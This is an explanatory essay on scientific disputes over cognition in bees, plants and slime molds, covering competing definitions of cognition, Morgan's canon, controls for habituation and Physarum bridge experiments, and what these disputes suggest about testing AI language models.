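# What disputes over cognition in bees, plants and slime molds teach about attributing cognition to AI

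## Why bees, plants and slime molds are disputed cases

Comparative cognition is the study of how different species gain and use information. Its early subjects were mostly primates, birds, dolphins and whales. Researchers have since applied the terms memory, learning and decision-making to insects, and then to plants and single cells, and each time other scientists have objected that the terms no longer fit. For example, a bee may seem to count, a pea seedling may seem to learn, and a slime mold may seem to find the shortest route through a maze. Critics sometimes doubt such results, but more often they accept them and dispute how to interpret them.

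Computer programs now pass tests that psychologists wrote for people, and observers disagree about whether a pass means the same thing for an AI system as for a person. The biological disputes began several decades earlier, and several of them centered on mistakes that anyone testing an AI system can also make.

### Three organisms

Bees are the most familiar kind of subject of the three, with a tiny brain and the senses, nerves and muscles usual in animals. The behavioral ecologist Lars Chittka, who has worked on honeybees for decades, reports that they recognize individual human faces, remember where distant flowers are and pass the location on, according to Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems*. Nobody in the dispute denies that bees learn. The open question is how much of their behavior requires more than the simple kinds of learning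 that most animals share.

Plants have no neurons or brain, and they act mainly by growing. In *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, Rosciglione (2026) treats any measurable change in growth, movement, chemistry or internal state as plant behavior if it depends on information from outside the plant and affects how the plant later interacts with its surroundings. For example, when light reaches a shoot from one side, auxin, a hormone that regulates how far cells lengthen, gathers on the shaded side of the stem. The cells there grow longer, and the stem bends toward the light. Plants also send electrical signals through their vascular tissue, so an insect's bite on one leaf can trigger defenses in other leaves.

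No single organ controls any of this. *Plant cognition after Darwin* (Pecere, 2026) discusses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that a plant is partly an individual and partly a community of stems and shoots. Godfrey-Smith was writing about subjectivity, but his view also complicates claims about learning, because anyone making such a claim has to say which part of the community learned. Growth is also slow and hard to undo, so an experimenter has far fewer responses to count in a plant than in a bee. *Mimosa pudica*, the touch-me-not, is an exception and a convenient subject because it folds its leaves within seconds of a disturbance.

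*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mold, which is neither a plant nor an animal. In the stage that experimenters study, it is a plasmodium, a single giant cell with millions of nuclei in a shared body of fluid. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) reports that it can cover 900 square centimeters under ideal conditions and that it creeps at up to 5 centimeters an hour. It engulfs bacteria, yeasts and small particles. Its leading edge spreads out as a fan, with a network of tubes behind it in which fluid flows back and forth every one to five minutes. The same contractile proteins that work in human muscle produce this pulsing. Where the cell's surface meets food, the pulsing quickens and the cell softens, so fluid flows that way and the body follows. Light and certain salts stiffen the cell and restrict the flow. A severed piece reorganizes itself within minutes into a complete slime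 mold, so an experimenter can make many genetically identical subjects from one, but this makes it less clear what counts as an individual.

The bodies of bees, plants and slime molds challenge different assumptions about what cognition requires. The doubt about bees is how much a small brain can do. Plants have many specialized cells but no neurons, and the slime mold *Physarum* is a single cell.

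### Learning, cognition, intelligence and consciousness

Much of the dispute over plants comes from people conflating learning, cognition, intelligence and consciousness. Learning is a change in behavior that results from experience. Cognition is broader, and rival definitions differ widely in what they require. A common working definition, which the psychologist Sara Shettleworth proposed and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adopts, covers the mechanisms by which an animal takes in, processes, stores and acts on information. The word "animal" excludes plants and slime molds. Rosciglione uses "intelligence" more narrowly, for flexible problem solving by an organism with more than one possible response. Consciousness means having experiences at all.

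Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another. Some plants flower only after a long cold spell, so they must retain some trace of the winter, yet Rosciglione does not count that trace as learning. Learning does not imply feeling either, though participants on both sides have treated the two questions as one. Monica Gagliano, a biologist who reported learning in *Mimosa* and in peas, also describes plants as sentient. Discover's *A String of Unusual Experiments Claim to Show Plants Can Think* recounts that the plant physiologist Lincoln Taiz set his 2019 criticism of her experiments within a definition of biological consciousness. A reader of that exchange could wrongly conclude that peas must feel in order to learn. From here on, this report discusses consciousness only where a researcher's argument depends on it.

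Most of the experiments look for one of three forms of learning. Habituation is a learned decrease in response to a repeated stimulus. Someone who moves into an apartment beside a railway wakes at every train in the first week and sleeps through them by the third. A decrease caused by fatigue or dulled senses, such as going deaf, does not count. If the sleeper still wakes when a child coughs, they can still hear and respond, and so have habituated to the trains. Sensitization is an increase in response after repeated exposure, as when a dripping tap that was hardly noticeable at ten o'clock is unbearable by midnight.

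Associative learning is learning that one event predicts another. A dog that runs to the door when its owner picks up the leash has learned an association. In the standard laboratory case, the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov worked with dogs, which salivate at the taste of food without any training. After a sound had come before the food often enough, the dogs salivated at the sound alone. An animal can also associate its own actions with their results. A cat pawing at a box with food inside opens it by accident at first, but over many attempts it repeats the movements that work and gradually drops the others.

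A test records only what the subject did on that occasion. Cognitive scientists therefore separate performance from competence, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates it with a student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Because talk of "knowing" might seem to favor human subjects, the paper also defines the two terms without it. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The distinction also matters in animal studies such as the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's body and watches whether it uses its reflection to find and remove the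 mark. An animal that leaves the mark alone may not recognize itself, or it may not care about the mark.

### From Darwin's root tip to basal cognition

The dispute about plants is older than any of these experiments. Charles Darwin and his son Francis pressed, burned and cut the tips of young roots and found that the part above the tip then bent away from the injured side. In 1880 they concluded, in a passage that Pecere reproduces, that the tip "acts like the brain of one of the lower animals", because it receives impressions and directs movement elsewhere. Supporters of plant cognition often cite this sentence. On the preceding page, the Darwins noted that plants have no nerves or central nervous system, so the comparison was about the tip's function, not its material. The psychologist Gustav Fechner had already asked in 1848 why only nerves should be able to carry mental activity, though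 he admitted that he lacked sufficient evidence for his own answer.

A smaller line of work dealt with single-celled organisms. In the 1950s, Beatrice Gelber looked for learning in one of them, *Paramecium*, and Reid lists her work beside studies of amoebas and *Stentor*. Research on plants suffered from its association with *The Secret Life of Plants*, a 1973 bestseller that credited plants with mind reading and a taste for Beethoven. Pecere traces scientists' lasting prejudice against the whole subject to that episode.

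The revival came in 2005, when supporters founded the provocatively named Society for Plant Neurobiology. František Baluška, a botanist who helped organize the field's first symposium, told a reporter that "neuron" came from the Greek for a vegetable fiber and that it might be time to "steal it back" (quoted in Stokes's *Plant neurobiology sprouts anew*). Brenner, Stahlberg and colleagues (2006) set the field the task of explaining how plants process information from their environment in its founding statement, *Plant neurobiology*. According to Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, they had three main pieces of evidence: plants send electrical signals over long distances, they make chemicals that act in animal nervous systems, and they appear to move auxin between cells in small packets, much as neurons release their transmitters.

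Thirty-six scientists replied in the same journal the next year, in a letter with the same main title (Alpi, Amrhein and colleagues, 2007). They wrote that there is no evidence of neurons, synapses or a brain in plants. They argued in detail against comparing auxin to a neurotransmitter. Auxin travels from cell to cell over long distances, which neurotransmitters do not, and the evidence that it moves in packets was weak. Many plant cells also connect directly through fine channels, and if electrical signals can pass through those, the cells have little need of a chemical messenger like a neurotransmitter. The signatories granted that plant cells produce electrical impulses like those of neurons and contain substances resembling neurotransmitters, but denied that these similarities amount to shared structures. They objected to building a field on "superficial analogies and questionable extrapolations".

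The letter was persuasive on anatomy, and in 2009 the society voted to drop "neurobiology" from its name. It is now called the Society of Plant Signaling and Behavior. Anthony Trewavas, a prominent defender of plant intelligence, still regards the letter as alarmist and complains in *Plant intelligence dux* that no opposing statement ran beside it. The letter's larger weakness is that anatomy cannot settle every question the program raised. Plants' lack of neurons rules out learning only if learning requires neurons, which is one of the points in dispute.

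The two sides have made little progress since. In *Understanding otherness*, Nick (2025) introduced a new round of papers in the botanical journal *Protoplasma*. He found the participants arguing about terminology, historical quotations and one another's debating tactics, with hardly any new experiments. He asked them to define their terms, then design tests that their own side could fail.

Plant neurobiology later became allied with a broader program called basal cognition, a name coined in 2018 by Pamela Lyon of the University of Adelaide. Its researchers study sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in organisms with simple nervous systems or none. As Reid summarizes their reasoning, complex cognition must have evolved from something simpler, so biologists should begin with the simplest organisms that show the relevant abilities and work up, as they do with other traits. This is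 a good reason to look for such abilities in a slime mold, but it cannot establish that a slime mold has them, because the simpler thing from which cognition evolved might not have been cognition.

### Two opposite errors and Morgan's canon

Anthropomorphic bias is crediting a system with human capacities without sufficient evidence. A well-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his owner gave unconsciously. Anthropocentric bias is the opposite error, holding a system to human standards without justifying them. Millière and Rathkopf describe one form, auxiliary oversight, as taking every test failure to mean that the system lacks the ability being tested.

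Researchers made the second error with domestic dogs. Experimenters hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did poorly at finding the reward, and early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container was distracting them, and several other measures now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects. The task measured something besides what its designers intended, though nobody had cheated or been careless in the way Hans's admirers were.

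The best-known safeguard in the field, Morgan's canon, guards only against attributing too much cognition. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. He gave the example of a dog that opens a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog first lifted the latch by accident, and trial and error can explain the rest, so researchers need not assume that it understands latches.

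Many scientists now read Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations. Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and simplicity is a poor guide here because it can be measured in several ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of chimpanzees. Explaining their behavior by association alone assumes fewer mental processes, but explaining it by the same kind of causal learning found in humans, their close relatives, may assume fewer evolutionary changes.

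The standard objection to Morgan's canon is that it guards against over-attributing cognition by encouraging under-attribution. Fitzpatrick argues in *Against Morgan's Canon* that if over-attribution needs correcting, so does under-attribution, and that a researcher whose data fit both a higher and a lower explanation can remain neutral. This argument is decisive against the version of the canon that tells researchers to accept the lower explanation by default. It has less force against a milder version, which Fitzpatrick also identifies, that tells them only to withhold belief in the higher one. He quotes a textbook that applies the milder version to honeybees, advising readers to accept the more advanced capacity only after "eliminating every other possibility". Following that advice doesn't require saying anything false about bees, but hardly any result in psychology could eliminate every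 other possibility, and the rule sets no comparable standard for the claim that the bee is only associating.

A more modest use of the canon avoids the objection. When experimenters already know that a species learns by association, as honeybees do, they have an empirical reason to rule out that explanation before proposing another. In plants and slime molds, associative learning is itself the disputed "higher" capacity, so the lower explanations to exclude are ones such as fatigue, injury and ordinary growth toward light.

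### Why the comparison with AI comes now

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, propose that people who test AI systems should borrow from the study of animals. They raise this now because AI systems do things that people once thought only humans and other animals could do, and researchers have begun giving these systems psychological tests in large numbers. Most of these tests were designed for people. Comparative psychologists have spent over a century adapting tests to subjects with different bodies and histories, and have made mistakes both by attributing too much cognition and by attributing too little. Voudouris and colleagues name bees, plants and slime molds among the cases in which researchers have already extended the word "cognition" beyond its original uses, and they ask whether it might next be extended to computers.

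Many of the AI systems in question are language models, programs that take in text and assign a probability to each possible next piece of it. A language model can write long passages by repeatedly choosing a likely piece and adding it to the text. Developers train it on huge amounts of text, most of it written by people, adjusting the numbers inside the program so that it assigns a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. In a later stage, called post-training, they adjust the model further using examples of good answers and rewards for correct ones.

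Both errors have already occurred with AI. Image-recognition programs sometimes outscored people at naming objects, which suggested that they recognized objects much as people do. Then researchers changed the images in ways that no person could see, and the programs' accuracy collapsed because they had relied largely on superficial features such as texture. The opposite error occurred with arithmetic. Language models used to fail at sums with long numbers, which suggested that they could not handle numbers at all. Part of the trouble was that a model receives text in chunks, so "100" may be a single symbol while a longer number is split awkwardly into several. When experimenters reduced that problem, performance rose sharply.

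The comparison with organisms is looser in one respect, because a language model's humanlike answers could be imitation. The model learned from human writing, and its training rewards such answers. *Physarum* has not learned from human writing, so imitation can't explain why it behaves like an animal solving a problem. A skeptic therefore has a stronger case against attributing a human mind to a language model based on its answers. Some people conclude that human cognition is the only proper standard for these systems. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a place to start looking, but not as a list of conditions that a system must meet, because experiments could then no longer show whether a model has a given ability.

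## Choosing a definition of cognition before testing

An investigator who gives up the human standard still needs some standard, and that choice can determine whether an organism counts as cognitive before any experiment begins. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, adopt definitions under which everything alive is cognitive. The philosopher Fred Adams uses a definition that excludes plants and slime molds. The two sides could agree on every observation of a pea seedling and still disagree about whether it is cognitive.

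Much of this work concerns minimal cognition, the simplest set of capacities or processes that would justify calling a system cognitive. Pamela Lyon dislikes the word "minimal" because it suggests a watered-down version of the real thing. Lee (2023) answers in *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?* that a single cell is a minimal living thing but is still fully alive. Psychologists may contrast cognition with perception or emotion, but the philosopher Joe Gough notes that in this debate the term includes at least some of both. Philosophers have proposed many candidates for the "mark of the cognitive", meaning whatever would distinguish cognitive processes from all others.

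### Starting from what living things need

The biogenic approach bases its definition of cognition on the needs of living things rather than on human psychology. Lyon set it out in 2006, and Colaço (2023), in *Connecting Unconventional Cognition to Humans*, quotes her plan to ask "psychological questions as if they were biological questions". One of her principles ties cognition to a more or less continuous assessment of what the organism needs, what its circumstances allow and whether its current activity is working. Bacteria do something like this when they swim toward food. They compare the chemicals around them with those of a moment before, which requires short-term memory, and use the difference to steer.

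*Reframing cognition* (Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues, 2021) divides cognition into a toolkit of capacities that researchers can study fairly independently, including sensing, memory, learning, decision-making, communication and valence (treating something as good or bad for oneself). Lyon's full definition, published the year before, covers the mechanisms by which an organism becomes familiar with its surroundings, values them and deals with them productively in order to survive, grow and reproduce. She built on Shettleworth's definition, which lists psychological elements such as perception and memory. In *The cognitive cell*, her 2015 paper on bacteria, Lyon explains that she also wanted to include what cognition does to keep an organism alive.

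The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had gone further in 1980, describing living as a process of cognition. In their view, an organism that maintains itself must already distinguish what helps it from what harms it. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken objected in 2006 that if living and cognition always go together, we learn little about a thing by calling it cognitive. They proposed a narrower definition that requires sensorimotor coordination, meaning that an organism senses its surroundings and moves in response.

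Van Duijn and colleagues contrast two abilities of the bacterium *E. coli*, in an example retold in *Approaching Minimal Cognition* (Brancazio, Segundo-Ortin and McGivern, 2020). The bacterium prefers to feed on glucose, but when only lactose is plentiful, a chemical switch called the lac operon turns on the machinery for digesting lactose. It can also swim toward higher concentrations of a useful chemical, an ability called chemotaxis. The lac operon adjusts the bacterium's metabolism to whatever food is there, while chemotaxis moves the bacterium and so changes what its metabolism has to work with. Van Duijn and colleagues count only chemotaxis as cognitive. They also treat this coordination of sensing and movement as built on top of a metabolism, so a machine with a sensor and a motor but no metabolism would not qualify.

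Barandiaran and Moreno proposed a stricter definition the same year. They describe a bacterium's swimming as only "cognitive-like" behavior. For them, a cognitive system must sustain a repertoire of behaviors and be able to reorganize itself to produce new ones, and they argue that a nervous system makes this possible.

### Requiring internal states that can be false

Adams starts from a different tradition, cognitivism, which treats cognition as computation over representations, internal states that stand for things. These representations must also have non-derived content, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation and can be false. A red pin on a map has only derived content, because it stands for a city only if people decide that it does. A rat's representation could have non-derived content. The rat might turn left because something inside it represents the food as being on the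 left, even though the experimenter has moved the food. Auxin gathering on the shaded side of a stem varies with the light, but on Adams's view that doesn't make it a representation that could be false.

Lee gives two reasons for taking this requirement seriously. First, cognitivism is a mainstream framework with a long record of explaining human thought, so Adams's test is not arbitrary. Second, the requirement keeps cognition separate from behavior. Scientists normally cite cognition as a cause of what an animal does, and if cognition were only a name for sophisticated behavior, it could not explain that behavior. A supporter of Adams can therefore accept that a plant's behavior is sophisticated and still ask what produced it.

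Lee grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody has shown plants to have the right kind of representation. Plant scientists rarely explain growth by computation, and those who do often confuse a computer model of a plant with a plant that computes, which is like thinking a storm computes because a weather model does. Most defenders of plant cognition instead reject the requirement for representation. Lyon and Keijzer, in *The Human Stain*, attack the underlying idea that natural cognition works like a digital computer. Others turn to enactivism, which locates cognition in the interactions by which an organism keeps itself going, though some enactivists also doubt that plants are cognitive.

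### Operational thresholds

Two papers from 2026 try to give conditions for cognition that a biologist could check. Rosciglione attributes cognition only where an organism combines several signals according to context, selects flexibly among possible responses, and retains or uses information beyond the immediate stimulus. The organism as a whole must also adjust in a way that a simple stimulus-response description can't capture. These conditions exclude many complex biological processes. For example, Rosciglione counts the wound signals that travel from a bitten leaf as information processing, but not as cognition by themselves. Root growth toward better soil might qualify if experiments show flexible selection among responses.

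Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, requires a cognitive system to use feedback to guide its behavior, maintain the internal conditions it needs to keep existing, respond differently because of past encounters, and change over longer periods in ways that prepare it for what may come. The idea of maintaining internal conditions comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who studied how systems keep quantities such as body temperature within survivable limits. This requirement also distinguishes memory from a mere trace. A bent branch retains the effect of an old force, but the bend does not help regulate the tree's survival.

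Rosciglione and Šekrst disagree about priming, in which a mild stress prepares an organism for a harsher one. In an experiment that Šekrst cites, researchers warmed 19 species of soil fungi to 35°C and later to 40°C. Eight species grew better during the second heating than fungi that had not been warmed first. Šekrst counts this as history-dependent regulation and so as part of the case for fungal cognition. Rosciglione agrees that priming in plants is compatible with minimal memory, but does not consider it enough for cognition.

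Another of Šekrst's examples shows a weakness in her account. Fukasawa, Savoury and Boddy let a wood-decaying fungus grow from one block of wood across soil to a second. They then moved the original block to fresh soil, away from the second. The fungus regrew mostly from the side that had faced the other block, as if it remembered the direction. But that side might have carried more fragments able to start new growth. Šekrst acknowledges this possibility but replies that memory is a lasting structural bias toward past food. On that definition, the uneven fragments would themselves be the memory, so a count of the fragments on each side could never be evidence against her claim. To distinguish this block from the bent branch, someone would need to show that the bias helps the fungus regulate its own survival.

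### Four cases under six definitions

None of these authors judged all four cases below, so most entries apply their published conditions to cases they did not judge. The thermostat is an ordinary household one that switches a heater on and off.

| Definition | Thermostat | Pea seedling | Slime mold | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biogenic (Lyon) | Excluded: no needs of its own | Admitted: senses and responds in order to live | Admitted: same reason | Admitted: same reason |
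| Sensorimotor (van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken) | Excluded: no metabolism | Contested: moves mainly by growing | Admitted: senses food and moves to it | Admitted: coordinates senses and flight |
| Self-reorganizing behavior (Barandiaran and Moreno) | Excluded: fixed behavior | Excluded: no nervous system | Excluded: no nervous system | Admitted: nervous system and varied behavior |
| Representational (Adams) | Excluded: people supply any meaning its states have | Excluded: no accepted evidence of representation | Excluded: no accepted evidence of representation | Contested: depends on whether its states can be false |
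| Rosciglione's thresholds | Excluded: stimulus and response describe it fully | Contested: flexible selection not established | Contested: simpler explanations remain | Admitted: learns and chooses flexibly |
| Šekrst's criteria | Excluded: past events leave it unchanged | Contested: depends on what counts as anticipation | Admitted: past feeding shapes later growth | Admitted: meets all four |

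The honeybee has the strongest case for cognition, but even that case is not entirely secure. A bee that flies to where a feeder stood yesterday may have a false representation of the feeder's location, or it may only be repeating a flight that once led to food. Applying Adams's definition requires an experiment that distinguishes the two, while the bee counts as cognitive under Lyon's definition either way.

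Whether the pea meets Šekrst's criteria depends largely on whether growth counts as movement and what counts as anticipation. Lee cites work in which pea roots apparently preferred soil where nutrients were increasing over soil with a higher but steady level. That looks like preparation for the future, which would help the pea qualify. A skeptic could reply that the roots respond to the present rate of change without anticipating anything.

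Simple thermostats are an easy case, but some thermostats learn when a household wakes and heat the rooms beforehand, so they use feedback, retain information and act ahead of time. Šekrst's criteria still exclude them, because the temperature they regulate matters to the household's comfort and not to their own continued existence. Rosciglione's might exclude them only because she requires adjustment by an *organism*. The result would then depend on that one word, much as it did on "animal" in Shettleworth's definition.

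### The charge of circularity

Defenders of plant cognition complain that such wording decides the question in advance. Lyon and Cheng trace the habit to the early nineteenth-century biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who would not ascribe any mental function to an organism whose nervous system was too simple for it. Under a strict version of that rule, nothing a pea seedling did could count as evidence of cognition, and the conclusion that only animals are cognitive would follow from a definition based on animals.

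The complaint is weaker against Adams, whose condition concerns a kind of process and does not mention animals. Plants fail it for lack of evidence, which could still be found. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo, who defend plant cognition, reply that requiring representation assumes the falsity of theories that explain cognition without it. That objection is fair if Adams presents the requirement as neutral between theories. He also needs to tell experimenters what would count as evidence of representation in a plant, because he has already said that sophisticated behavior is not enough.

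Skeptics can make the same complaint about definitions that start from life. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) write in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* that the basal cognition toolkit is based on capacities researchers had already observed in bacteria, so it is no surprise that bacteria have them. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) defines cognition as an organism's acquiring, transforming, storing and using information to regulate what it does, and then states that all life forms have cognition. Lyon and Cheng themselves observe that using information about the environment to survive, which has been proposed as a sign for recognizing alien life, is what they mean by cognition. But if being alive is enough, a slime mold has cognition whether or not it can solve a maze, so testing it in one adds no evidence.

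Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims point out a further problem with defining every organism as cognitive. That definition would mean that cognition began when life did and that later evolution only elaborated it, so biologists could no longer ask which lineages gained or lost it. They are just as critical of assuming from the start that only animals with neurons are cognitive, and they want the question left open to evidence.

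A definition can fairly exclude things, as defining mammals partly by milk excludes lizards. But people on both sides have made the mistake of building their verdict into the definition and then reporting it as a discovery. Colaço explains why the resulting arguments persuade so few people. A supporter reasons that plants meet a definition and are therefore cognitive, while a skeptic agrees that they meet it but finds the conclusion absurd and so rejects the definition.

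### Studying abilities without drawing a boundary

Lee proposes setting aside the question of whether plants count as cognitive. In his "piecemeal approach," researchers would look for cognitive features, which are typical of cognition but perhaps neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Some are abilities, such as associative learning, and others are causes of those abilities, such as electrical signaling. Researchers would then map which features plants have and how closely each resembles its counterpart in animals.

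The Venus flytrap suits this approach. Touching a sensitive hair inside the trap leaves an electrical charge that lasts up to about twenty seconds. If something touches a hair again before the charge fades, the charge crosses a threshold and the trap closes. A biologist can measure how long the charge lasts, compare it with electrical changes in neurons, and test whether experience alters the response. Deciding whether the flytrap is cognitive would answer none of these questions. Lee draws a parallel with viruses, since deciding whether they are alive would not show how they resemble living cells.

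An obvious objection to Lee's approach is that it replaces the question of whether plants are cognitive with the question of which cognitive features they have. He replies that answering the second question is, in one sense, finding out what is cognitive about plants. He adds that questions about these features would remain even if Adams won the argument. Lee's approach is good advice for an experimenter, but it leaves open how to decide which features count as cognitive. Heart muscle also conducts electrical impulses, and hardly anyone takes that as a sign of cognition in the heart. Lee accepts that his approach assumes a list of cognitive features without explaining what unites them.

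William Ramsey thinks the capacities and processes we call cognition don't need to have anything in common. He regards cognition as a loose cluster of them, with typical examples near the center and doubtful ones at the edge. Working out what another person is thinking might be nearer the center than perception, though both appear in cognitive science textbooks. On this view, asking whether plants have the essence of cognition is a mistake, because there is no such essence. But textbooks deal largely with people, so a list drawn from them could make humans the standard again without anyone arguing for it.

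*Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes comparing explanations instead. It first examines three philosophical accounts of information and concludes that plants plausibly process information on each, but that processing information in any of these senses is not enough to make them cognitive. It then offers the Explanatory Parity Heuristic, which compares the best explanation of an ability in a clearly cognitive animal with the best explanation of a plant's behavior. If both rely on similar ways of organizing information that do similar work, that is some reason to extend the same kind of explanation to the plant. This support covers only that ability, and it disappears if a rival account explains the behavior equally well without appealing to information.

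The paper suggests applying the heuristic to experiments in which pea roots seemed sensitive to risk when their nutrient supply varied over time. If an account based only on local growth explained the pattern just as well, the heuristic would not support a cognitive interpretation. Researchers may disagree about which explanation is best, but they can design experiments to distinguish between explanations more easily than between definitions.

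Developmental biology offers some encouragement for working this way. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims write that biologists have never settled on a definition of "development". Some reserve it for certain multicellular groups, while others also apply it to single cells. The comparative study of how development evolved flourished anyway, partly by finding genes that very different animals share.

### Whether the word still does any work

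Without a boundary, calling a system "cognitive" may end up meaning only that it deserves investigation. Colaço calls this the Mere Honorific Conclusion. He doubts that any defender of plant or slime mold cognition would accept it, but he thinks their position leaves them open to it, because they admit that these organisms differ greatly from humans and often rely on definitions that their critics reject.

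Michael Levin, a biologist who supports basal cognition, has been asked why we don't call what slime molds do "schmognition" instead. According to Colaço, he answered that separate words would get in the way of a single account covering slime molds and people. Keijzer (2021) also wants a single account, and proposes a general boundary, which he calls cobolism, to give the cognitive sciences a clear target.

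Colaço accepts the aim but argues that supporters should show that their broader concept improves the understanding of humans, whom everyone already accepts as cognitive, or leads to new research on them. Pointing out similarities between cases is not enough, and neither is fitting one mathematical model to them, because one model can describe very different things. Lee similarly argues for treating cognition as a guide to what to look for, and mentions a proposal to compare dopamine's role in learning in mice and plants. That could justify using the concept to plan an experiment, but it would not show that the concept is true of plants, since a mistaken analogy can also lead to a useful experiment.

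The objection therefore counts against claims about "cognition" in general, and much less against claims about particular abilities. Evidence that a plant habituates is a definite finding, whether or not the plant is cognitive. Anyone who then calls the plant cognitive should say which definition they mean and what the label adds to the finding.

### What to fix before the experiment

Rosciglione's rule is to operationalize each term, or define it as something measurable, before interpreting a result. An investigator studying learning should specify which kind, because habituation and associative learning need different tests. An investigator studying memory should specify how long the effect must last and what physical change might underlie it.

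Testing for decisions takes even more preparation. If a root grows into one of two patches of soil, an investigator who wants to call this a choice should first state what the alternatives were and what information reached the root. They also need a measure of preference and a control for simpler causes, such as one patch being easier to penetrate. If they intend to conclude that the plant is cognitive, they should also state their definition of cognition and which result would count against the claim.

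Researchers who fix a definition before testing can still revise it later. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims treat working definitions as starting points that researchers can adjust as evidence comes in. Revision becomes a problem when someone changes a definition to preserve a conclusion and then counts the old result as support for the new definition.

A researcher might claim that finding the shortest path through a maze is enough for minimal cognition, then report that a slime mold has done it. But in 2010, Lagzi and colleagues showed that a drop of oil can also find the shortest path, given a suitable chemical gradient. The researcher could accept that the oil drop is cognitive, admit that the maze was a poor test, or add a requirement that the solver be alive. Adding the requirement rules out the oil drop and keeps the slime mold, but only because of a difference that was known before the test.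 If the researcher excludes every nonliving solver this way, no maze result can count against the test. A skeptic who had accepted the maze test could likewise add a requirement for neurons after the slime mold passed.

The researcher could revise the test honestly by proposing that a solver counts as cognitive only if it does better on a second attempt because of what happened on the first. The researcher would then run both the slime mold and the oil drop through a new maze twice, and either might fail.

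## Testing whether a change in behavior is learning

A slime mold that does better on its second trip through a maze might not have learned anything. The first trip could have left it hungrier, and hunger might make it move faster. Fatigue can also be mistaken for habituation, since a tired organism responds less too. Experimenters therefore need controls, which are comparisons whose results should differ depending on whether learning or something else caused the change.

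### Three controls for habituation

One control is to present a different stimulus, like the child's cough that still wakes the sleeper beside the railway. Another is to withhold the stimulus and see whether the response returns, as when the sleeper spends a month in the country and wakes at the first train after coming home. A third tests for what psychologists call dishabituation, the return of the response to the old stimulus right after a new one. If a smoke alarm goes off at midnight and the sleeper then wakes at the 12:15 train, fatigue or damaged hearing can't explain why they had been sleeping through the trains, because the alarm wouldn't have fixed either.

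All three effects are among the ten hallmarks of habituation that Rankin and colleagues set out in 2009, and which Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) list in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*. The possible causes of a weakened response predict different patterns:

| Cause of the weaker response | Response to a different stimulus | Response to the original after rest | Response to the original right after a novel stimulus |
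|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Strong | Returns | Returns |
| Fatigue | Weak | Returns | Stays weak |
| Generally dulled senses | Weak | Returns | Stays weak |
| Lost sensitivity to one stimulus | Strong | Returns | Stays weak |
| Lasting injury | Weak | Stays weak | Stays weak |

Recovery after rest is weaker evidence of habituation than it seems, because tired muscles recover too. The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is a loss of sensitivity to one stimulus. For example, a cell might remove its receptors for one chemical and keep the others. Of the three controls, only dishabituation can distinguish this from habituation, and it isn't perfect, because a sufficiently alarming stimulus can temporarily make an organism respond more to everything.

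### Bridges of quinine and caffeine

Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, applied the first two controls to *Physarum*. Every day for five days, each slime mold had to cross a 13-millimeter bridge of agar gel to reach fresh food. For 210 of them, the bridge contained a bitter substance that *Physarum* avoids, either quinine (140) or caffeine (70). Another 200 crossed plain agar.

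On the first day, slime molds facing plain agar took about an hour to enter the bridge and another hour to cross it. Those facing quinine took two and a half hours to enter and four to cross, and they put out only a thin extension. Those facing caffeine waited almost five hours but then crossed at normal speed. Over the following days, the quinine and caffeine groups entered sooner and put out wider extensions. By the sixth day, their extensions matched those on plain agar in size and shape, though the quinine group still crossed somewhat slowly and the caffeine group still entered late.

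On the sixth day the researchers also swapped the repellents for some of the slime molds. Those trained on quinine avoided caffeine as strongly as slime molds that had never been exposed to either substance, and those trained on caffeine avoided quinine. General fatigue or dulled senses would have weakened the response to both substances. After two days of plain bridges, the quinine group avoided quinine as much as on the first day, but the caffeine group recovered only partly.

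This is good evidence that exposure to a repellent changed how the slime molds responded to it. It is weaker evidence of habituation in the strict sense, because Boisseau and colleagues reported no test of dishabituation. They thought the change probably occurred at the sensors, and suggested that repeated exposure might reduce the number of quinine receptors or make them harder to activate. A critic could call this a loss of sensitivity to one chemical.

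### Merging trained and untrained slime molds

When two genetically identical slime molds touch, they can merge into one cell. In *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) trained 2,190 slime molds on bridges containing salt, which repels them, while 2,190 others crossed plain bridges. They then merged the slime molds in groups of two to four, in 19 arrangements, and gave each merged cell a salty bridge to food. Merged cells with at least one trained member crossed faster than those with none. In about 72% of cases, the part that reached the food first came from an untrained slime mold.

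In another experiment, they let pairs merge for one hour or three before separating them. Untrained partners separated after one hour still avoided salt, while those separated after three hours crossed it like trained ones. The veins that join two merging bodies become visible after about two hours, so whatever carries the change may need them to flow across.

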